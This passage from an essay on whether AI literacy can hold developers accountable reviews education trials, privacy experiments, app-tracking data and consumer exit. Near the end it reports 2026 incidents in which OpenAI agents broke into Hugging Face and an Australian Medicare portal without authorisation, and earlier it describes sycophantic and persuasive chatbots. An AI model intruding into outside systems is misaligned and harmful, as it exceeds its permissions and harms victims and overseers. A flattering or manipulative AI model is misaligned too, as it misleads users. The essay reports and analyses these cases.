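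*The Relation Between eHealth Literacy and Health-Related Behaviors* found a correlation of 0.31 between people's skill with online health information and how healthily they behave. As with the surveys of financial knowledge, the correlation doesn't show that teaching people this skill would change their behaviour.

### Critical thinking a year later in Rwanda

The best evidence against rapid decay comes from a randomised trial in 84 Rwandan secondary schools, reported in *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025). In 42 of the schools, teachers attended a three-day workshop and then taught one class per school ten 40-minute lessons on judging claims about treatments, including why to be cautious about small studies. The other 42 schools followed the usual curriculum.

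At the end of term, the lessons had raised the share of students who passed a critical thinking test by 37 percentage points. A year later the difference was still 32 points, with pass rates of 50.5% in the taught group and 19.5% in the other. About a quarter of the students in each group missed the second test.

This result is encouraging for AI literacy, because judging a health claim takes similar skills to judging a claim about an AI product. It shows that teenagers can retain a general way of reasoning, not just facts. But the main outcome was a score on a test that the research team designed around the concepts it had taught. Nobody yet knows whether these students make different choices about their health. Half of the taught group also failed the test, so we can't assume that a course produces an informed public.

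### What reduced smoking

Smoking may be the best-known case of the public learning something a powerful industry wanted to play down. About two in five American adults smoked when the US Surgeon General's 1964 report publicised the link with lung cancer, and around one in nine did by the early 2020s. But over the same decades, governments raised cigarette taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and US states sued the manufacturers, so the overall decline doesn't show how much effect the information had by itself.

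Studies of individual programmes isolate the effect of information better. *A systematic review of interventions in primary care to improve health literacy* (Taggart, Williams and colleagues, 2012) covered 52 studies. Sixteen measured smoking, and eight of those found a significant improvement. Three of the four studies of individual counselling found an improvement, as did four of the six studies of written materials, but neither of the two studies of group classes did. These are few studies, and some had no control group. They tentatively suggest that personal advice helps some people to quit and that classes, the format most like an AI literacy course, may not.

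Taxes and smoking bans affect people whether or not they have had health education. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by about 4% in rich countries. Bans remove occasions to smoke and also protect other people from secondhand smoke.

The lawsuits changed how the tobacco companies behaved. In a 1998 settlement with 46 states, the largest manufacturers agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, give up several kinds of advertising and make internal documents public. People learned from those documents what the companies had known about their products, which no health course could have taught at the time.

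Information probably helped bring about these measures, since voters who think smoking is harmless have little reason to support a tax on it. This indirect route is the best argument from tobacco for the political version of the AI claim. It was also slow. The settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report and required state governments with the power to sue.

### The Dutch privacy experiment

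Privacy research allows a direct comparison between types of teaching. Boerman, Strycharz and Smit (2023), in *How Can We Increase Privacy Protection Behavior?*, tested three approaches on Dutch adults:

- The threat message gave three reasons to worry: companies build sensitive profiles of people, people can't control who holds their data, and sellers can set personalised prices.
- The training showed people, step by step, how to opt out of personalised advertising, accept only necessary cookies (small files that websites use to recognise visitors) and install Ghostery, a browser add-on that blocks trackers. It praised them after each step and gave them a digital badge.
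- The fatigue message acknowledged that people were probably tired of hearing about privacy, then described the same three measures as simple and effective.

There were eight groups, one for each possible combination of the three messages, including none. All eight groups, even the one that got no message, first read a short text telling them that they should protect their privacy.

The researchers questioned 1,000 people in November 2020, 799 of them two weeks later and 465 about two months later. They asked how often people did 11 things to protect their privacy, on a scale from 1 (never) through 3 (monthly) to 6 (always), and sorted these into three types of behaviour. The averages for people who had only the training, and for those who had no message, were:

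| Behaviour | Group | Start | Two weeks | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking tracking | Training | 2.10 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Blocking tracking | No message | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.24 |
| Rejecting cookies | Training | 3.13 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| Rejecting cookies | No message | 3.25 | 3.40 | 3.57 |
| Deleting cookies and history | Training | 3.15 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| Deleting cookies and history | No message | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.24 |

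Training increased the blocking of tracking at two weeks and at two months, but it increased cookie rejection only at two weeks. Its effect on deletion was statistically significant only at two months.

Boerman and colleagues suggest that the difference between blocking trackers and rejecting cookies comes from the effort involved. A person installs a tracking blocker once and it keeps working, but has to reject cookies again on every new website. Consistent with this explanation, trained participants went on blocking trackers even though their extra faith in the blockers had mostly faded within two weeks. If the same holds for AI products, teaching people to switch off a chatbot's use of their conversations for training should have a longer-lasting effect than teaching them to check its answers.

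The cookie effect faded only partly because people forgot their training. Trained people rejected fewer cookies at two months than at two weeks, but the group that received no message had started to reject more, perhaps because the opening text or the repeated questions prompted them.

The deletion result is the least convincing, because the training did not teach people to delete anything. The researchers tested 42 changes in behaviour across different messages, combinations and dates. Seven were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The blocking results were consistent and are unlikely to be due to chance, but the isolated deletion result could be.

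The other two messages had little effect. The threat message made people more likely to say they would block tracking, but it did not change what they reported doing at two weeks or two months. Participants already rated the threat between 5.5 and 6.1 out of 7, so there was little room to alarm them further. The fatigue message did not reduce fatigue, though it slightly increased cookie rejection at two weeks.

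Adding messages to the training didn't help either. Boerman and colleagues write that training and the fatigue message together had the strongest short-term effect on cookie rejection, but their own averages rose by 0.79 points for the combination and 0.93 for training alone. With the threat message instead, the rise was only 0.59. Many AI literacy courses begin with the dangers of AI, and this result suggests they should go straight to what people can do about those dangers.

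The training's effect on blocking, averaged over all four conditions that included it, was about 0.32 standard deviations at two weeks and 0.23 at two months. That is more than twice the usual effect of financial education, but participants reported their own blocking. At two weeks, they also saw a shortened version of their message just before answering, which may have influenced their answers. The final questionnaire did not include this reminder.

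The number of participants fell from 1,000 to 465, partly because the survey company invited people to the later rounds only until it had filled its quotas. The researchers had planned for this drop. Average age, gender balance and concern about privacy hardly changed, but the share with a high level of education rose from 31% to 37%, and one condition ended with only 48 people when the researchers had wanted at least 55. The people who remained may also have been more diligent than those who left, in which case the training would probably do less for the wider public.

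### The control paradox

Teaching people how tracking works, or about the laws that govern it, has had less success. Boerman and colleagues describe two earlier studies of adults, both led by Strycharz, in which lessons on the technology and the law made people see data collection as less serious and less likely to affect them. People who feel less threatened do less to protect themselves, so the lessons indirectly made participants less inclined to turn off personalised advertising or reject cookies.

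"Indirectly" here means that one of the lessons' effects, the change in how people saw the threat, tended to reduce protection. Other effects could have increased it, and Boerman and colleagues elsewhere summarise this research as showing no effect. The studies are therefore better evidence that general knowledge fails to increase protection than that it leaves people worse off overall.

Boerman and colleagues explain the result with the "control paradox", a term from a 2013 paper by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein. People who know more about privacy feel more confident about managing it, so they underestimate the risks and may disclose more. Boerman and colleagues also cite a study in which the people who knew most about cookies and data collection were the least concerned and were less inclined to protect their data.

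Confidence does not always have this effect, though. The Dutch training also made people more confident that they could protect their privacy, and they reported protecting it more. This is probably because the training tied their confidence to particular actions, whereas a lesson on data protection law can leave people thinking that someone else is dealing with the problem. A lesson on civic AI literacy that describes regulators and safety tests could reassure people in the same way, unless it also shows them what they can do when those fail.

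### Apple's changed default

Until April 2021, an iPhone app could use the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies follow one phone across different apps, unless the owner had found the setting and turned tracking off. Apple's App Tracking Transparency reversed this default. An app now has to ask permission through a standard prompt, and Apple withholds the identifier unless the user agrees.

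Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect of Apple's change to its tracking default, using data on billions of advertising slots in 19 countries. Koschella runs an advertising technology firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that companies could track fell from 73% before the change to 18% between October 2021 and March 2022. On Android phones, where the default stayed the same, the share remained at about 94%. The fall was smaller in most other countries, and smallest in Indonesia, at about 24 points.

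By a rough calculation, giving every iPhone user in the US a course as good as the Dutch training would raise the untrackable share of traffic from 27% to about 35%. Apple's change raised it to 82% without any teaching. The calculation assumes that the training's two-month effect of 0.23 SD would carry over to real tracking and that the tendency to avoid tracking follows a bell curve.

Apple changed the default, but its prompt also made refusing as easy as agreeing, and most people who saw it refused. Apple could also enforce their answer because it controls the identifier. Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, pooled 54 papers on ways of steering people's privacy choices and found no evidence that defaults work better than information, incentives or changes in presentation. The size of Apple's effect may therefore depend on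 its combination of a default, an easy question and technical enforcement, and a weaker version might achieve much less.

### Why reported opt-in rates differ

Anyone who looks up how many people accept tracking will find very different figures, largely because they are shares of different groups. Kraft and colleagues' breakdown for one day in March 2022 shows how this happens. Adults made up 93% of US Apple users (Apple doesn't let apps track children). Of those adults, 54% had left their phone open to tracking requests, apps had asked 93% of that group, and 36% of the people they asked said yes:

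$$0.93 \times 0.54 \times 0.93 \times 0.36 \approx 0.17$$

An app company could truthfully report an opt-in rate of 36% when 17% of traffic could be tracked. The 36% leaves out people who had blocked all tracking requests in their phone's settings, who probably care most about privacy. Kraft and colleagues count advertising slots instead of people, so heavy users weigh more in their figures. Apps can also choose when to ask, for instance just after a player reaches a new level in a game.

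Cookie banners produce the same confusion. Kraft and colleagues cite a German field experiment in which 4% to 42% of visitors responded to a banner, depending on its design, and 67% to 83% of those who responded gave consent. A company that wants to show that its users are happy with tracking can quote the second range.

### Prompts that increase disclosure

The techniques that protect people's data can also be used to extract more of it, and they seem to work better for extraction. In Ioannou and colleagues' meta-analysis, attempts to increase disclosure had larger effects than attempts to reduce it. Kraft and colleagues cite a small American experiment in which 55% of people consented to cookies overall, but 77% did when the banner had no button for refusing immediately.

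App companies have tried this with Apple's prompt, part of which they can write. Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, in *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission*, examined 4,000 iPhone apps and found that 59% of the prompts used "dark patterns", meaning wording that misleads users, rewards them for agreeing, confuses them or leaves out what the permission is for. In a study of 114 participants, they also found that such prompts could convince people that agreeing guaranteed better features, or that refusing protected all their sensitive data.

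Literacy could help people recognise and resist manipulative prompts. But a company can rewrite its prompts whenever it likes and test new wordings on its users until one works, so a course would have to be updated just as often.

### How small and how short-lived the effects are

The common summary of "small and fast-decaying effects" describes neither field well. In health, the effects on behaviour are probably small, if the exercise trials are a better guide than the counts of successful studies. Whether those effects fade quickly is mostly untested, because so few studies followed people for long enough. The Rwandan trial contradicts the claim of fast decay for critical thinking.

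Practical privacy training had a moderate effect, and how long it lasted seemed to depend on the task. Blocking, which needs little further effort, lasted for two months, but by then the increase in cookie rejection had mostly disappeared. General knowledge about technology and law had no clear benefit to begin with.

Even the successful training left the companies free to carry on as before. Judging by Kraft and colleagues' prices, such training would put little pressure on them to change. Advertisers in the US paid 51% more to reach a trackable iPhone user than an untrackable one. If every user took the hypothetical course described above, the average price of an advertisement would fall by about 3%. If a fifth of users took it, the price would fall by about 0.6%, which a company might not notice. Apple's change cut the average price by about 21%.

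This hurt app companies, but some looked for ways around Apple's change. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of British apps which found that many could still collect enough information about a phone to track groups of users or, against Apple's rules, to identify individual phones by their characteristics. Apple said its change would help maintain users' trust, so public concern about privacy may have influenced the decision. But Apple made that decision itself, and could do so because it controlled something the app companies needed.

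## What AI literacy teaching has been shown to change

Researchers have tested AI literacy lessons for only a few years, mostly in small, short trials. People who take the lessons usually score higher on measures of AI literacy. It is less clear that they then use AI better, and the trials provide little evidence of how long any improvement lasts.

### Gains in AI literacy scores

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis of 16 articles on school lessons about AI, found an average gain in AI literacy of 0.89 SD (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.24). A gain of that size means the average pupil who took the lessons would outscore about 81% of those who did not. The equivalent figure for the effect of financial education on financial knowledge is 58%. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean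 classrooms*, which pooled 64 studies from 2019 to 2023, found a nearly identical overall effect of 0.90.

These averages are probably too high. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses of a related subject, learning with the help of AI, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Studies of lessons about AI may not have the same problem, but researchers and journals have similar reasons to prefer positive results. The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of publication, but it covered only 16 articles, so this is weak evidence against bias.

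Evaluations of AI literacy tools typically rely on people's ratings of their own literacy, as Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. These ratings can be a poor guide to what people do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) asked French pupils how they saw chatbots, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. The pupils' answers had practically no correlation (0.01) with how well they solved problems using a chatbot. Trials that observe people using AI are therefore more informative.

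### A four-minute text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a short text could stop students from believing a chatbot when it was wrong. They randomly assigned final-year high school students in Estonia to read either the full text or only a general introduction. The full text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

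The students then saw eight maths puzzles meant for grades 7 and 8, each with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and the students had to decide whether to use each one.

Overall, participants accepted 52% of the wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru call over-reliance. The rate was 49% among those who had read the full text and 56% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, those who had read the full text rejected 37% of the right answers (under-reliance), compared with 19% in the other group, and this difference was statistically significant.

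The trial had only 36 students, 19 of whom read the full text, so its results are very uncertain. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points, which would cut it by half, to a rise of 13. A trial this small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is nearly one standard deviation, or about nine times the usual effect of financial education on behaviour. The increase in under-reliance is also very uncertain, at 2 to 33 points, and amounts to less than one extra puzzle per student.

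Puppart and Aru cite earlier trials with the opposite result. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In another, by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that the results may differ because people trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. That is possible, but their trial is so small that its result may not conflict with the earlier ones.

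Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so taking longer was linked more to general suspicion than to good judgement. Suspicion alone was also of limited use, because students who rejected a wrong answer then had to solve the puzzle themselves, and they succeeded in only 22 of 69 cases.

### A two-hour workshop in France

Clerc and colleagues had more encouraging results with a longer, more practical lesson, a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils in grades 8 and 9, typically aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why they fail. They then worked in small groups on prompts, the instructions typed into a chatbot. For each prompt, they predicted whether it would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

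Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to help with six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
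| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers more accurately. Its final scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but both groups earned only a little over half the marks, even with the chatbot's help.

The workshop did not clearly make pupils better at telling good prompts from bad ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that it instead made them more likely to act on their doubts, by rewriting a prompt or asking another question. It may also have helped them rewrite good prompts without making them worse. Pupils in the control group did worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but workshop pupils did not.

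Class timetables, rather than random assignment, determined who attended the workshop, which left 76 pupils in one group and 40 in the other. The classes may have differed in science ability, which Clerc and colleagues did not measure. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Workshop pupils had to attend twice to be counted and control pupils only once, so the workshop group may have contained more pupils who attended regularly.

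The team did not test the pupils again after the second day, or without a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the new habits lasted. The result fits the Dutch privacy experiment, in which practising specific steps worked better than warnings. But the Estonian and French studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that practice made the difference.

### Agreeable and persuasive chatbots

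Chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether people could learn to work around it. The 60 participants, who were 50 on average and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items for imaginary survival situations, first alone and then after a discussion with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, partly because the chatbot repeated their mistakes.

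After two of the four tasks, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts. The other learned tactics against sycophancy, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. These tactics made the chatbot less likely to rank a wrong item exactly where the user had. But the chatbot was no less likely to recommend the wrong items, and neither group's final rankings measurably improved.

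Both groups saw the AI literacy video, so the trial can't compare basic teaching with none. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that literacy and better prompts may not be enough and that the systems themselves need to change. That seems reasonable, although 60 people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

Fan and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a randomised trial of 274 US adults in December 2025. One group played the part of a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, going through the stages of its training. The other watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with a chatbot that tried to get a donation for Save the Children, get money for no particular cause, or steer them towards a featured hotel.

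The role-play cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If the chatbot would otherwise persuade half of people, it would persuade about 37% after the role-play. The confidence interval for that 37% runs from roughly 25% to almost 50%, so the true benefit could be large or trivial. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, and the test came in the same session. These are close to ideal conditions for finding an effect.

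Some of the effect may have been indiscriminate caution, as in Estonia. People who had done the role-play were also less likely to donate to the charity, though the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about any one scenario. But those who did pay gave more on average to the charity than donors in the control group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). This hints at better judgement, but it is based on even fewer people.

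A larger and longer trial has finished, but its results have not been posted. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial with 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing, China. A computer randomly decided which classes would have access to AI and which would learn a five-step decision-making routine, over four weekly sessions. The students later took tests without the routine's prompts, one of them after a delay.

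This could provide some of the missing evidence on retention, but data collection ended less than six weeks after the last session. Xiong also registered the trial only after it was over, so readers can't confirm from the public record which analyses were planned in advance. Of the 120 students who had both AI and the routine, 114 took the test of how they handled AI advice, compared with 103 of the 120 who had AI alone. If weaker or less motivated students were more likely to miss the test, the comparison could be misleading.

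### Overconfidence and enthusiasm for AI

Other researchers have compared people who already differ in AI literacy, without teaching them anything. Some results seem to suggest that literacy backfires.

In a 2024 study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 246 people in the United States used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. On average, they solved 13 but thought they had solved 16.5. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. In a press release that Neuroscience News ran as *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

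The word "brings" implies a cause, which these studies can't establish. The correlation was 0.21, and 0.20 in a second study, so technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated themselves. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, after they had done the problems. Someone who tends to rate themselves generously would score high on both AI literacy and overestimation, whether or not they knew anything about AI.

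In the second study, the 207 people who worked without AI were also overconfident, overestimating their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the 245 who used it. The finding that should worry educators most is that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly did not score any higher.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly used objective tests of AI knowledge, which avoids the problem with self-ratings. Across seven studies, they found that people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it. Most people expect the reverse. All 36 executives the team asked at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at the more AI-literate customers.

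Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems more magical to them, especially when it does something that appears to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour. For tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, people who knew more were keener to use AI. Fear doesn't explain the main result, since the more literate people were less afraid of AI and thought it more capable and more ethical.

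The pattern also depends on the product. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the only one of the seven studies that asked people how often they had used real AI tools, which had 401 participants. For image generators, health apps and other tools that most participants had never tried, each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used them in the past six months. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the association was weaker and statistically significant only with some sets of control variables.

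None of this shows that a course would discourage people from using AI. It may instead change how they use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on chatbots but not how much, though this too is a correlation.

If the link between low AI literacy and enthusiasm is real, it weakens the market version of the claim, which depends on companies caring about their most careful customers. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from shifting their marketing and product development towards customers with lower AI literacy.

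### Why knowledge of AI goes out of date

Someone can remember a lesson about AI and still be misled by it because the models have changed. This is less of a problem in financial education, since the way compound interest works doesn't change. Lessons about a chatbot's typical errors or telltale signs are the most likely to become outdated.

Advice on spotting chatbots' mistakes can go out of date. In Puppart and Aru's trial of October 2024, ChatGPT included a six-year-old in its solution to a puzzle about four people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, and in another puzzle it calculated that an object weighed −200 grams. A teacher at the time could reasonably have told students that chatbots are bad at logic puzzles and that absurd steps in the working reveal their mistakes. The first claim is obsolete, because the leading models of late 2026 can do research-level mathematics. The second could do harm,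 because a student who finds no absurd steps may trust an answer that is wrong for a subtler reason.

Better models also change the value of suspicion. Let $q$ be the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, $o$ the rate at which people accept wrong answers, and $u$ the rate at which they reject right ones. The share of answers that people handle wrongly is then:

$$(1-q)\,o + q\,u$$

With the rates from the Estonian trial, this gives:

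| Share of answers that are right | Handled wrongly after the introduction only | Handled wrongly after the full text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | 37.5% | 42.8% |
| 80% | 26.5% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 37.4% |

The gap between the groups grows from about 5 points to 16 as the chatbot improves, because suspicious people have more right answers to reject. These figures are at least as uncertain as the results of the 36-person trial they are based on. They also assume that people don't adjust to a better chatbot, and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, when believing one wrong answer about a medicine could be much worse than ignoring many right ones. Still, a lesson that only makes people more suspicious will tend to do more harm as models improve. Habits such as checking an important claim against an independent source should stay useful for longer.

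The research also goes out of date. Puppart and Aru, Daniela Fernandes's team, Koyuturk and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all used GPT-4o, and Clerc and colleagues mainly used a smaller version of it. People may find it harder to catch newer models' errors or resist their persuasion.

### From using AI well to scrutinising developers

The trials above measured what people did with a chatbot's output, such as whether they accepted an answer, asked another question or handed over money. None counted complaints, votes or attempts to find out what a developer was doing. They are therefore evidence about how well people protect themselves, and only indirectly about whether literacy can check a developer's power.

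Using AI well also puts little pressure on developers by itself. A student who notices that ChatGPT is wrong and solves the puzzle alone has avoided a mistake, but OpenAI loses nothing and may never hear about it. Skill could even reduce the pressure, because people who can get decent answers from a flawed product have less reason to complain about it.

Researchers could test whether lessons lead to civic action, but they would need much larger trials than the one by Fan and colleagues, which had 141 people in its taught group. A trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in complaints used in the earlier illustration, from 1% to 1.3% of adults.

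Regulators' records could make such a trial cheaper, as administrative records did for the nine-year follow-up of Brazilian students. Researchers could also pick an action that more people take. Or they could offer the lessons at randomly chosen libraries shortly before a local vote on an AI contract, then count how many people from each area turn up.

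## Consumer choice: what users can observe and whether leaving affects a developer

People who are unhappy with an AI product can stop using it, but this checks the developer only if enough of them leave that it loses more than it gains from the conduct they object to. Each user first has to notice a fault, realise that the developer is responsible and find an acceptable alternative.

### Exit and voice

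The distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the standard account of how customers respond to a worsening product. Leaving usually takes less effort than complaining but gives managers less information, because they can't tell from a fall in sales what is wrong. Complaints can identify the fault, but managers find them easier to ignore, especially if the people complaining have nowhere else to go.

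Hirschman thought that a company recovers best when some of its customers are alert and others are inert. The alert ones leave early, which warns the company, and the inert ones keep paying while it fixes the problem. If he was right, a literate minority of users might be enough for consumer choice to check an AI developer.

He also saw two ways exit could fail. The customers who care most about quality often leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. If all the competing products have the same fault, unhappy customers move from one to another. Each company then gains roughly as many customers as it loses, so none has much reason to fix the fault.

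### Quality that stays hidden after use

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when buyers can't judge quality before they pay. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $7,000 for any car. Owners who value their good cars at $9,000 won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain on the market.

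A developer that delays a model for six months of extra safety testing has a similar problem to the owner of the good car. If customers can't distinguish its model from a less tested one, they won't pay more for it, and the developer loses six months of sales. Brand names can help, as Akerlof pointed out, because buyers who feel cheated can avoid the brand in future, but they first have to find out that the product was bad.

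Buyers of a used car soon learn its quality, but there are other goods whose quality they can't judge even after use. Economists call these credence goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, introduced the idea and gave the example of an operation to remove an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

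AI products mix qualities that users can see with qualities that they can't:

| Possible fault | Can users notice it? |
|---|---|
| Unpleasant tone, high price, adverts, tight usage limits | Yes, in ordinary use |
| False answers | Sometimes, if they check |
| A switch to a different model | Sometimes, from a change in style |
| Poor results in internal safety tests, misbehaviour by unreleased models, security failures | Usually only after someone discloses them |

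AI literacy helps most with the second and third rows. The third row matters more than it may seem. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Public complaints mostly concern the first row. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, found that 73% of comments about pricing and subscriptions were negative, as were 91% of those about adverts. These complaints are reasonable, but a developer could resolve all of them without doing any more safety testing.

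Users sometimes notice a fault that matters for safety. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But users had helped cause the fault. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A developer that gives its customers what they like may therefore make its product worse in ways they notice only later.

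### How the 2026 agent incidents became known

In June and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) got into outside organisations' computer systems while OpenAI was training or testing the agents. Two of these cases involved faults that a customer could not have observed.

One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and its staff contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and knew that an AI agent had carried them out, but it could not tell which model the agent used.

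OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack the same day, not knowing that its own agents were responsible, according to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July OpenAI found related misbehaviour in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that the two incidents were the same. It announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

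The other case took much longer to come out. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents a minister later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

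The prime minister announced the breach in late September, more than three months after it happened. Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that OpenAI admitted it should have notified the government sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response.

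A victim with good monitoring discovered the first incident, and the developer discovered the second in its own records. Expert users of ChatGPT could not have discovered either one by using it. The Medicare agent, for instance, was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Hugging Face could not identify the developer even from a full record of the attack.

Publicity did have an effect that didn't depend on customers. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to review its own tests, and that the review found three intrusions the company had missed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Official bodies and specialist evaluators then started their own inquiries.

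### Why disclosure alone does not close the gap

Making developers disclose more is an obvious remedy, but even full disclosure of incidents would help only if customers used the information. The law may also leave large gaps in what developers must disclose. Slabe cites a legal analysis that found the new US state laws on AI arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider describe mandated disclosure as perhaps the most common and least successful form of regulation in American law. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them clearly, and people read, understand and apply them. A single document may be too long to read, and even if each one is short, people receive far too many of them, from loan terms to privacy policies.

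AI literacy could help people understand a developer's disclosures, but they would still need time to read them. Developers publish "system cards" that describe how they tested a new model, and some are more than a hundred pages long. Comparing three chatbots by their system cards would mean reading a few hundred pages, then doing it again a few months later when the companies release new models.

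Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions that people and companies already make. Users must get the information in a usable form when they are choosing, and it must change what they choose. Companies must then notice the change, link it to the disclosure and find it worthwhile to improve.

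Their best-known example is Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants to display hygiene grades since the late 1990s. Diners see an A, B or C in the window just before deciding whether to go in, and they can usually find another restaurant nearby. If a poor grade drives customers away, the owner notices and knows why. An early study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the policy in 2019 with more data and found no discernible effect on illness, so even this favourable case is in doubt.

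An app store could show a safety grade next to the download button, which would save users time. But whoever assigns the grade would still need inside access to the developer, just as the inspectors who grade Los Angeles restaurants go into the kitchens. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies mainly to consumers. A journalist, a rival's engineers or a large business customer may read a hundred-page document even if consumers don't.

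### Easy to leave, but few places to go

AI users have alternatives and switch between them. A working paper by Mark Egan, Dominic Russel and colleagues examined US credit and debit card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the four companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Customers increasingly treated the services as close substitutes and switched more around major model releases.

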